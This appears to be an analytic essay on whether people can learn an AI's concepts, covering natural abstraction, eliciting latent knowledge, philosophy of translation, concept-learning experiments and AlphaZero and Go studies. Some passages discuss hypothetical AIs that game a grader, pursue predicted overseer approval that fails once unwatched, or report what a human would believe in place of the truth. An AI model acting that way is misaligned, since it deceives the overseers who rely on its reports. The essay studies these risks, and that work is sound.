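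Large models may also be more confident than people. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) tested this by flattening the models' probabilities. With a flattening factor of 2, for instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two words would become 0.75 and 0.25. Flattening improved surprisal's contribution to predicting reading times by up to 89 percent. That such a simple correction works suggests that much of the mismatch comes from the models' overconfidence rather than from which words they rank as most likely.

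Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, but the brain's response to its meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they first see it. The eyes may therefore have to move on before the reader has fully worked out how the word fits the sentence. Consistent with this, Michaelov and Levy found that the Pythia models fitted reading times best at about the stage of training when their predictions were closest to these simple statistics. On this account, large models stop matching people's eye movements because they have learned deeper patterns in language, which people also understand.

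The decline isn't universal either. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on the same Chinese text and tested them on three sets of reading times. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time readers spent on each word. Values can't be compared between rows because the datasets differ in size.

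| Material | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

As models got larger, results on the novel kept improving, but results on the news and the encyclopedia-style passages got worse. Michaelov and Levy's explanation fits those two better than it fits the novel. Zhu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about model size from a single dataset, and their warning applies equally to the English results.

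Brain scans give mixed results too. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same decline in brain scans, which is harder to explain by the timing of eye movements. Surprisal depends only on a model's final predictions. When researchers instead use the model's internal states, which are closer to its concepts, the match with brain activity levels off as models grow. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 billion did much worse.

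Capable language models may also have to resemble people to some extent. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers deliberately made models less brain-like and found that they became worse at language tasks. The researchers concluded that linguistic ability requires some similarity to the brain. That makes sense for tasks defined by human language, but it gives less reason to expect similarity in an AI that designs proteins or finds mathematical proofs like those AI systems produced in 2026.

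### Quantum fields and everyday objects

None of these measurements covers the systems that Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about, which would be far more capable than people at almost everything. Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" in a 2022 passage quoted in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, and doubted that the contents of even GPT-3 would translate into human thinking. His 2024 reply to Wentworth was milder, so the two disagree less than the 2022 passage suggests. The remaining disagreement still has large consequences, since Wentworth writes that if natural abstraction fails, it would be reasonable to put the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, because people couldn't reliably express any instruction or goal in terms the AI uses.

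As an example of how the hypothesis might fail, Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model includes people, since people are made of those fields, but the AI never uses the concept of a person in its reasoning. Someone giving it an instruction about people would have to specify that instruction in terms of quantum fields.

One commenter objected that such an AI could easily use human concepts when it needed to, just as physicists can answer a mechanics question without considering relativity. Wentworth, who was arguing for a position he doesn't hold, replied that the AI would have no reason to. To pass an exam, it could predict which marks on the paper would lead the grader's hand to write a high score, without thinking about what the questions mean.

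Another commenter explained why this would be dangerous even if the AI's answers were always right in training. Suppose its task is to predict what a human overseer would approve. While the overseer is in the room, the AI can predict a physical event, the sound of the overseer saying yes. Once the AI acts alone, there is no such event to predict. Its behavior then depends on how it extends a rule about fields to cases without an overseer, and many possible extensions have nothing to do with approval.

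Everyone in the exchange agreed that no real system could simulate the world in this way. Wentworth's side argued from that limit that even a superhuman AI has to summarise. In a gas, chaos makes the fine details unpredictable, so the AI would be left with the same few quantities that people use.

This argument is strong for gases, but elsewhere it depends on why people discard the details. Some details are useless to anyone, while others would be useful but are too many for a human mind to handle. Suppose three numbers capture 90 percent of what anyone could predict about an economy, and 3,000 numbers capture 99 percent. A person has to use the three, but an AI can use the 3,000 and may never single out the three that people use. When people discard useful details because there are too many, efficiency favours different concepts as capacity grows, which roughly matches Olah's curve.

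About a year and a half later, Wentworth returned to the disagreement and agreed that an AI wouldn't use a concept like "easy to understand" in the way people do. He thought this mattered little because he would first want a strong AI to solve hard problems in science and engineering, which shouldn't require many concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. Fewer concepts would then have to match between people and the AI. But a supervisor judging an engineering plan would still want to know whether it harms anyone, and "harm" is much closer to the concepts on which Yudkowsky expects a mismatch.

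### When a model has no place for our concepts

*Eliciting latent knowledge* treats the same possibility as a worst case to plan for. Christiano and colleagues consider giving people the best model of the world that a computer search can find, assuming people could then judge the vault's plans for themselves. They hope the new model would add facts about transistors and keep the concepts "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, it drops the familiar concepts, and people can't tell from it whether the diamond is safe, even though it predicts the camera's images very well.

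They describe several forms the mismatch could take. An AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects, a picture they find helpful but unlikely. It might instead use higher-level concepts that people lack, such as principles about how ideas spread through a society that never refer to what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's way of thinking has no short description and people wouldn't recognise its parts as abstractions. They also think models may become harder to understand as they reach and pass human ability.

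A mismatch would also make it harder to train the AI to answer questions honestly. Training could produce a translator, which finds the diamond in the AI's own model and reports where it is. It could equally produce a simulator of human judgment, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people can check them. Training often favours simpler solutions, so which one it produces may depend on which is simpler.

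Suppose it takes 1,000 lines of code to simulate a person's judgment, and 300 lines to translate across each layer that separates the AI's concepts from ours, such as from fields to atoms or from atoms to molecules. The translator needs 600 lines for two layers and 1,200 for four, while the simulator stays at 1,000 because its length depends only on the person. Training that favors shorter code would therefore select the translator at two layers and the simulator at four. So if Olah's fourth stage is real, an AI's answers about its plans could become less trustworthy as its concepts become harder to learn.

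Christiano and colleagues do not claim that this will happen, and they were unsure whether matching ontologies makes up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty. But they see some hope in the fact that understanding a finished model can be far quicker than inventing it. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave people the code. Discovering its rules unaided might have taken people tens of thousands of years. But if they could watch the code run and look for the parts that correspond to tables and chairs, the right correspondence might become obvious after only a few years.

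### What relativity shows about old and new concepts

Physics has already been through a change of ontology. In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that pulls objects together. In general relativity there is no such force, and objects follow the straightest available paths through curved space and time. Yet for slow objects in weak gravity, the newer theory gives almost exactly Newton's result,

acceleration = G × M / r²

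where M is the mass of the attracting body, r is the distance from its centre and G is a constant. The corrections are roughly of size GM/(rc²), where c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface that is less than one part in a billion, so engineers still use Newton's formula for bridges. Near the edge of a black hole it is about a half, and Newton's formula fails.

The analogy supports Wentworth's view that good concepts survive in better theories, and the translation theorem gives conditions under which they must survive. On this view, an AI with a deeper theory of the world could still recover "diamond" and "vault" in ordinary circumstances. According to one commenter on Wentworth's essay, Yudkowsky used to be fairly optimistic about this because he thought carbon atoms in a diamond were a stable concept.

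Other scientific concepts did not survive. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and nothing in modern chemistry corresponds to it. People don't know which of their current concepts will survive, as Newton's force did, rather than be abandoned like phlogiston.

Even where old concepts survive, knowing them isn't enough to derive the new ones. Newton's law can be derived from general relativity by assuming that gravity is weak and speeds are low, but many other theories would give the same law in that limit, so someone who knows only Newton's law can't derive curved spacetime from it. A person learning from an AI starts with the old concepts and needs the new ones. Physics students do learn general relativity, but a person invented it using mathematics that other people had developed, so the students' success is weak evidence about whether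 people could learn theories that no person could have found.

A supervisor might not need the new theory as long as the old concepts still apply to the plan. But a plan better than any people could devise may well work under conditions where those concepts no longer hold. For example, physicists before relativity assumed that two distant events either happened at the same time or did not, but in relativity the answer can depend on how the observer is moving. If a plan depended on a question like this, even an honest AI might have no correct yes-or-no answer to give.

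## Whether some concepts are beyond human understanding

According to claim 1c, people can in principle learn any natural abstraction, but Erik and colleagues add the condition "unless it is too complex for our brain". A summary can be far smaller than the system it describes and still be too large for anyone to hold in mind.

The DNA sequence that trees of one species share is a summary of this kind. The genome of a Norway spruce has about 20 billion letters, a tiny number compared with the number of atoms in a forest. But someone reading ten letters a second without a break would need more than 60 years to finish it, and would remember almost none of it.

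### Pointing to a summary

Wentworth replies that people can think about such a summary without holding it in mind. They can refer to "the DNA sequence these trees share", and the trees determine which sequence that is. They can work out how to estimate it and what it would help them predict. They can also learn new facts about something they have only pointed to. When people first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells, they learned something new about the same things they had already been calling trees.

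Being able to point to something, without understanding how it works, is sometimes enough to judge a plan. Suppose an AI proposes to save an endangered tree species by freezing seeds from 500 wild trees, and its supervisor wants to know whether this would preserve the species' DNA. The seeds contain the DNA, so the supervisor only has to check that they are genuine, varied and alive. A laboratory could sequence some of the seeds and compare the results with DNA from wild trees without knowing what any of the genes do.

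Now suppose the AI proposes to change 4,000 letters of the sequence so that the trees resist a beetle. The supervisor can refer to "the altered sequence" and confirm that the seedlings have it. But being able to refer to the sequence doesn't help the supervisor predict whether the trees will survive a drought in 30 years, which depends on what the altered letters do. Field trials would reveal some side effects, but not those that take decades to appear. The supervisor therefore has to predict what a change will do, rather than only check that something has stayed the same, as with the frozen seeds.

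Pointing also requires something definite to point at. There are many trees to sample, but "the idea behind move 37" refers to whatever produced one move in one game. If several ideas could have produced that move, the phrase may not pick out any one of them.

A reader of Wentworth's original essay pointed out that when a summary is too large for a person to learn in full, what they leave out depends on what they care about. A forester might learn the parts of a tree's genetics that affect timber, while a beekeeper might learn the parts that affect pollen. Even if Wentworth is right that goals don't change which natural abstractions exist, two people could shorten the same abstraction differently, and both might leave out the part that determines whether a plan is safe.

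### Translation and the moving islands

An AI's concept might instead be small enough to hold in mind but so foreign that nobody could learn it by building on human concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued that the extreme version of this idea makes no sense.

1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language. Two groups have entirely different schemes only if neither group's language can be translated into the other's.
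2. If nobody can translate some activity, there must be another reason to count it as a language. The best candidate is that its sentences fit the evidence, as ours do.
3. Sentences that fit all possible evidence are simply true. An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
4. People have no grasp of what makes a foreign sentence true apart from translating it. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if snow is white, and whoever states that condition has already translated the sentence.
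5. So nobody could have grounds for saying that a language was true but entirely untranslatable.

Davidson thinks partial failures of translation make sense, because people can describe them using the part that does translate. In his example, a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a "yawl", which is a similar kind of boat. If the friend can see the boat clearly, he probably uses the word differently rather than being mistaken about the boat. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this, because interpreters can't begin to work out what a speaker's words mean unless they assume the speaker is right about most things.

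The Pacific navigators who picture a third island show how this can work. The method is best known from the Caroline Islands in Micronesia, where it is called *etak*. Ben Finney writes in *Nautical Cartography and Traditional Navigation in Oceania* that navigators in Oceania sailed without instruments or charts. They remembered the layout of the islands and used a mental compass whose points were typically the places where known stars rise and set.

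Suppose the destination is 100 miles due west, and the reference island is 50 miles north of the midpoint of the route. The island is to the north-west at departure, due north halfway there, and to the north-east on arrival. The navigator never sees the island, and an imaginary one works as well as a real one. WordDisk's *Etak (navigation)* describes the method as a form of dead reckoning, which means estimating position from the distance and direction travelled. In *Movement in the Flow of Seafaring’s Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2024), the navigator "moves" the island from one star to the next while attending to the sea and the canoe. The voyage is half over when the island reaches the northern star.

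Edwin Hutchins explains in *Sailing the open ocean without instruments* that once out of sight of land, the navigators imagine that the canoe stays still and the islands move past it, an assumption that puzzled outsiders. Hutchins argues that this makes it simpler to keep track of the canoe, the islands and the stars together. Western researchers kept interpreting the system through their own tradition, in which the boat moves across a fixed chart. On that chart, an island off to one side has no obvious purpose except as a place to go in an emergency. The word *etak* literally means "refuge", which may have encouraged the mistake.

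Davidson's advice would have helped here. Navigators who reliably reach tiny islands are probably not planning to escape to places that don't exist, so an interpretation that implies they are is probably wrong. Hutchins based his own account mostly on other people's research, and says he can't be sure of it because he never sailed with the navigators. The sailor David Lewis learned from island navigators and tested their methods at sea without other aids. This comes close to the standard for a teachable concept, because he had to apply what he had learned to new voyages.

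People can therefore learn concepts that differ sharply from their own. But Lewis had the same kind of brain as his teachers, who could correct his mistakes, and the idea is small enough to explain in a paragraph. His case is not evidence about whether people can learn concepts that are hard because of their size.

Davidson's argument doesn't rule out concepts that are too large for people to understand. In *Nagel on Conceivability*, Edward (2009) discusses an objection by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel argues that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't conceive of some things that other adults can, so there may be beings who can conceive of things that no human can. Edward thinks this doesn't answer Davidson's reasons, and offers a different example. A child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player has resigned. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate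 in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child knows what a king, a move and checkmate are, but can't follow the explanation and never will.

Edward's example shows that translation does not guarantee understanding. Even if Davidson is right that any true statement by an AI could be put into English, a supervisor might know every word of the translation and still be unable to follow it. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) also argues that Davidson equivocates when he infers that there are no alternative conceptual schemes from the absence of untranslatable languages.

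Davidson imagined that people could translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that a Saturnian said it could translate Plutonian. He asked how people would know that the Saturnian was really translating. The same problem would arise if a weaker AI explained the concepts of a stronger one. People would need to test the explanations on new cases, since a fluent explanation could be wrong.

### Minds that cannot form a concept

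Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), argues that some concepts are permanently out of human reach. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property. Rats can't grasp some things that monkeys can, and monkeys can't grasp some things that people can. Armadillos can't do arithmetic, even though there is nothing mysterious about arithmetic. McGinn sees no reason to think humans are the first species without such limits.

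Colin McGinn's main example is the property of the brain that explains consciousness, which he calls P. He is sure that P exists and is perfectly natural, but argues that people cannot come to understand it.

1. By introspection, people learn about their own experiences but not about how those experiences depend on the brain.
2. By observing the brain, they learn about things laid out in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain experience.
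3. People can also infer things they don't observe, but the concepts they use for this extend what they have observed. The concept of a molecule, for instance, comes from imagining an ordinary object made much smaller. No extension of this kind leads from brain tissue to P.

P is another example of something people can refer to without understanding, since McGinn can argue about it without having any idea what it is. He also thinks a mind may be able to recognise a problem even if it can't understand the solution. A supervisor in that position would know that a plan needed explaining but could not follow the explanation.

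Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People might be able to state and use a true theory even if it never makes intuitive sense to them. In quantum mechanics, for example, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can picture this, but physicists use the equations to predict what particles will do.

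This is a good reply on the question of teaching, since people can apply a concept correctly even if it never feels natural. It works less well against McGinn's account of how people form concepts, which doesn't rest only on a feeling of bafflement. But McGinn admits that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. If people can form concepts through mathematics, his argument doesn't rule out their learning at least some of an AI's concepts that way. Vlerick and Boudry don't claim to have shown that human minds can grasp everything.

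### Whether memory and speed are the only limits

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view from McGinn. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He argues that any other obstacle would mean part of the world has no explanation, and he compares believing that to believing in the supernatural.

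In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch explained why he thinks speed and memory are the only limits on human understanding. He argues that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. If an alien or an AI understood something because of special hardware, people could add a device that did the same job. Any technology that made an AI think faster could also speed up human thinking.

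Patel objected that in one survey more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, although they might first have to learn much of the culture that science depends on. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Deutsch's claim is very hard to test because he can attribute almost any failure to learn to a lack of background or motivation.

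Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is also unfair to McGinn, who thinks an explanation can be entirely natural and still be available only to some minds. A more serious problem is that someone can run a program without understanding what it does. One commenter on Deutsch's argument imagines teaching his childhood self to manipulate the symbols of logic. The child could carry out any computation one step at a time, but he wouldn't know what it was for and couldn't work out the method again if he forgot it. The commenter accepts that he might come to understand anything if his brain were gradually enhanced, but his enhanced self might be unable to explain it to the person he is now.

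Deutsch's argument sets aside the limits that matter most to a supervisor. By his standard, people can understand an explanation that takes 10,000 years to read, but nobody could teach it to them. He could be right about what people can understand in principle even if they could never learn many of the concepts a superhuman AI uses.

### How difficulty grows with length

Psychologists have measured some of these practical limits. Jacob Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), asked people to learn invented species of amoeba that differed in a few simple features, such as the size and shading of the nucleus. He measured the complexity of each species by counting how many times features are mentioned in the shortest rule that describes it using only "and", "or" and "not".

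The table shows two species of the kind he tested. The nucleus of each amoeba is small or large, light or dark, and round or square.

| Nucleus | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| small, light, round | yes | yes |
| small, light, square | yes | no |
| small, dark, round | yes | no |
| small, dark, square | yes | yes |
| large, light, round | no | no |
| large, light, square | no | yes |
| large, dark, round | no | yes |
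| large, dark, square | no | no |

Each species includes four of the eight amoebas, so listing its members in full takes 12 mentions of a feature. The rule for species A, "small", takes only one. The shortest rule Feldman gives for species B is "small and either light and round or dark and square, or large and either light and square or dark and round". It takes ten, only two fewer than the full list.

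Participants saw all the amoebas on one screen, sorted into members and non-members of a species. They had 20 seconds to study species like these, then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say which belonged. Feldman tested 41 types of category with three or four features and found that people made more mistakes as the shortest rule for the category got longer. They also did worse when members outnumbered non-members. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. Much of the remaining variation was among categories with four features, so rule length may be a poorer guide for concepts with many features.

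Nick Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called this an important result in a restricted domain. Fass and Feldman (2002) extended it somewhat in *Categorization Under Complexity*, finding that description length also gave a good account of how well people learned a wide range of categories with two dimensions, including very irregular ones. These experiments measure how hard categories are to learn, but they don't establish whether any are beyond human understanding. Most people could surely learn species B in an hour.

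The length of a rule also depends on the available vocabulary. Species B consists of the amoebas with an even number of the properties "large", "dark" and "square", and this rule mentions each property only once. Feldman's participants presumably knew what an even number was, but it may not have occurred to them to count. A teacher could make the concept much easier to learn by suggesting that they count, and well-chosen intermediate concepts might make some of an AI's concepts much easier too.

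Studies of memory have found something similar. Psychologists use the word "chunk" for a group of items remembered as a single unit. In 2012, Fabien Mathy and Feldman found that people could hold about three or four chunks in short-term memory, and that patterned sequences of digits took up less room. Chunks can be large. In a study that Anders Ericsson and colleagues published in 1980, a student practised for more than 230 hours and increased the number of digits he could repeat from 7 to 79, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. With letters, he could still repeat only about six. Chunking therefore depends on knowing the subject, which is a reason to try teaching an AI's chess concepts to grandmasters first.

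Chunking helps less when every part of a concept depends on every other part. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this in 2005 by asking people with experience of statistics to interpret graphs in which several variables interacted. A participant might judge, for example, whether the effect of one ingredient on a cake depended on two others. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing.

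With enough time and paper, they could probably have worked through the five-variable graphs one combination at a time. If each variable has two possible values, there are only 32 combinations. But ten variables have 1,024, and 30 have more than a billion. Unless someone finds a pattern that makes it unnecessary to check most combinations, a person has to get the answer from a computer.

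## What people have learned from superhuman game-playing systems

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far of whether people can learn concepts found only in a machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they tried to teach some of AlphaZero's chess concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The network also contains human concepts such as king safety, but they looked for concepts that human players lack.

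### Finding a concept that has no name

The researchers first looked for where in AlphaZero's network there might be concepts missing from human play. They ran positions from AlphaZero's own games and from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions of activity that each set produced. At one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857, although AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the grandmasters'. The extra directions could contain such concepts, though a direction need not correspond to anything useful.

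Next, they picked positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something relevant late in training. They then searched for a concept for each position.

1. AlphaZero looks ahead by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it rated best and a worse one that it rejected. They skipped pairs with nearly equal ratings, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.
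2. They recorded the network's internal state after each move, calling it z⁺ in the chosen continuation and z⁻ in the rejected one.
3. They looked for a list of weights v that scores the chosen continuation higher at every step, so that v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ each time.
4. Of all the lists that do this, they took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

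Suppose the internal state had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the chosen continuation and (2, 3, 1) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3. The weights (4, 1, 7) also rank the two correctly, with scores of 20 and 18, but the 4 and the 7 contribute nothing to the difference, so the method selects the simpler weights. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best weights without getting stuck on weights that are only better than similar ones.

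Schut and colleagues treat the list v, which is a direction in the network's activity, as a candidate concept. Whatever v measures increases when AlphaZero follows its plan. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

A direction found in this way might fit only the position it came from. To find more examples, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions where AlphaZero's chosen continuation scored higher along the same direction than a rejected one at every step. They turned each of these positions into a puzzle with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

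### What the filters removed

Many candidate concepts were useless or already familiar to people, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's puzzles. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

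Students learned to solve a concept's puzzles faster from examples of that concept than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they did as well on the test puzzles as versions of AlphaZero that had trained normally for 10,000 to 250,000 steps.

The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions in human games, and then from the main directions in AlphaZero's games:

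novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a candidate only if this was positive however many directions they used.

The teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both.

The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the filter, so their results can show that some machine concepts are teachable but not what share are. If AlphaZero also relies on concepts that no student could pick up from a few examples, the filter would have hidden them. The 97.6 percent rejection rate doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable, because many of the rejected candidates may not have been concepts at all. Schut and colleagues report the figure when discussing how they chose the student, not as a rate of failed lessons.

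The student also shared AlphaZero's design and much of its training, so it might learn things that people can't and miss things that a grandmaster would understand at once. The search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction with few non-zero weights, and it looked for one concept per plan.

### What the grandmasters did

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero chose, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, their scores can't be compared with one another.

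| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, the grandmaster suggested moving a bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, where Black can drive it back with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. White would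 be losing after that exchange if the pawn had not moved.

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues can't say exactly what the puzzles have in common, but their best description is that the concept uses threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of White's pieces. So a person may sometimes be able to apply a machine's concept to new cases before anybody can put it into words.

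The grandmasters' comments suggest that the ideas were new and difficult. They called some moves "something new" and "not natural", and one grandmaster, even after seeing a solution, described it as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies mostly in how AlphaZero combines ideas and when it applies them. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Its concepts may therefore be fairly close to human ones, although the study may have favoured such concepts because they had to be learnable from a few examples.

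### How much the scores prove

The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without a lesson. Some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final set, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters might also have learned only to expect surprising answers, because someone who has just seen a dozen strange solutions will look harder for strange moves, whatever concept the solutions illustrate.

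Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious moves. That is reasonable, but it doesn't replace a control. They had already used a suitable control in their network experiments, where they trained some student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Teaching grandmasters with random positions too would show how much of their improvement depends on the particular concept.

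The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But an average of 0.85 from eight rises, three ties and two falls can't have a standard error below about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. A simpler test compares only the number of rises and falls, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11 percent of the time.

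Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It is good evidence that world champions can quickly learn something from AlphaZero's plans, and moderate evidence that they learned the concepts the researchers had found. The champions still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson. A supervisor who had learned a concept only that well could not safely use it to approve a plan.

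In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) extended the method to look for six human concepts in a different program, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Using its early layers, they could tell positions that showed a concept from those that did not with up to 85 percent accuracy. By the fifteenth of its 18 layers, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, and 65 percent.

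They also tested Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Directions learned from ordinary chess detected knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) 72 percent of the time in Chess960, down from 84 percent in ordinary chess. The program itself drops to near amateur level at Chess960.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers become alien. This matters for the relevance premise because those layers are closest to the choice of move. But the experiment shows only that six human concepts become harder to detect there. The deeper layers may simply drop information about the position that the program no longer needs once it has nearly selected a move. The study also didn't involve teaching people, so it doesn't show whether anyone could learn whatever replaces the human concepts.

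### How human Go changed

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, because a whole profession has studied superhuman programs for years. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and from 2017 anyone could download a program stronger than any person. Players can see a program's estimate of the chance of winning after each possible move, but they get no explanation of why one move is better than another.

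Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a program called KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. A move's quality was

100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

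with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move gave a 52 percent chance and the player's gave 49, the score would be 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much professional players improved after the programs became public. Before then, the average professional move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 30 percent. Players also made fewer large errors, and their worst mistakes were smaller. Younger players improved more than older ones. Professionals can't use programs during a match, so they must have remembered what they had learned.

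A player can memorise a program's moves without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues looked for signs of improvement that memorising would not explain.

- They left out the 40 percent or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still got better.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too.
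- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best line, where a memorised sequence would run out. Those replies also improved.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game, even when the new move wasn't KataGo's choice. Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record hardly changed this result, so players did not copy most of the new sequences directly from those games. Before 2016, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, but afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

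The replies to unexpected moves are the most convincing of these results, because they come closest to testing a concept on new cases. The first test is weaker than it looks, because a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or one that a player memorised from another program. None of the tests distinguishes an explicit understanding of a principle from a trained feel for good positions. The difference may not matter much for judging new cases, but a player with only a feel for the game would find it harder to tell when that feel no longer applies.

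Players clearly copied AI as well, particularly in the corners, where they rely on standard sequences that professionals refined over centuries. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often professionals used each eight-move sequence before and after 2017. The sequence that became the most common had almost never appeared before, then quickly reached 18.7 percent of the total. The combined share of the four most common sequences had been 8 to 13 percent for 15 years, then rose to as much as 37 percent. By a standard measure of concentration, variety fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally popular sequences to about 20.

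The best players changed their play the most. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8 percent of those begun by players in the top tenth of the rankings, and 52.6 percent of those begun by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that top players can work out why a program's sequence is good, and so know how to continue when the opponent responds differently. This fits the idea that people best learn things that are just beyond what they already know. But top players may also spend more time studying the programs, which would increase both copying and understanding.

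Some players dislike the resulting style of play. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) quotes Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his defeat by AlphaGo, comparing it to copying from an "answer key". Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the programs' choices more than 37 percent of the time. That is weak evidence of copying. In the game records used by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, which go back to 1950, about 40 percent of moves matched KataGo's choice, presumably because many positions have an obvious best move.

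According to an *MIT Technology Review* article that towforce (2026) quoted on a computer chess forum, even leading professionals still don't understand all of the programs' moves. About ten years of daily study has brought professionals closer to the programs' level, but they haven't reached it. This suggests that part of the programs' advantage is either very hard to learn or comes from calculation that no person could do.

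### New words for machine concepts

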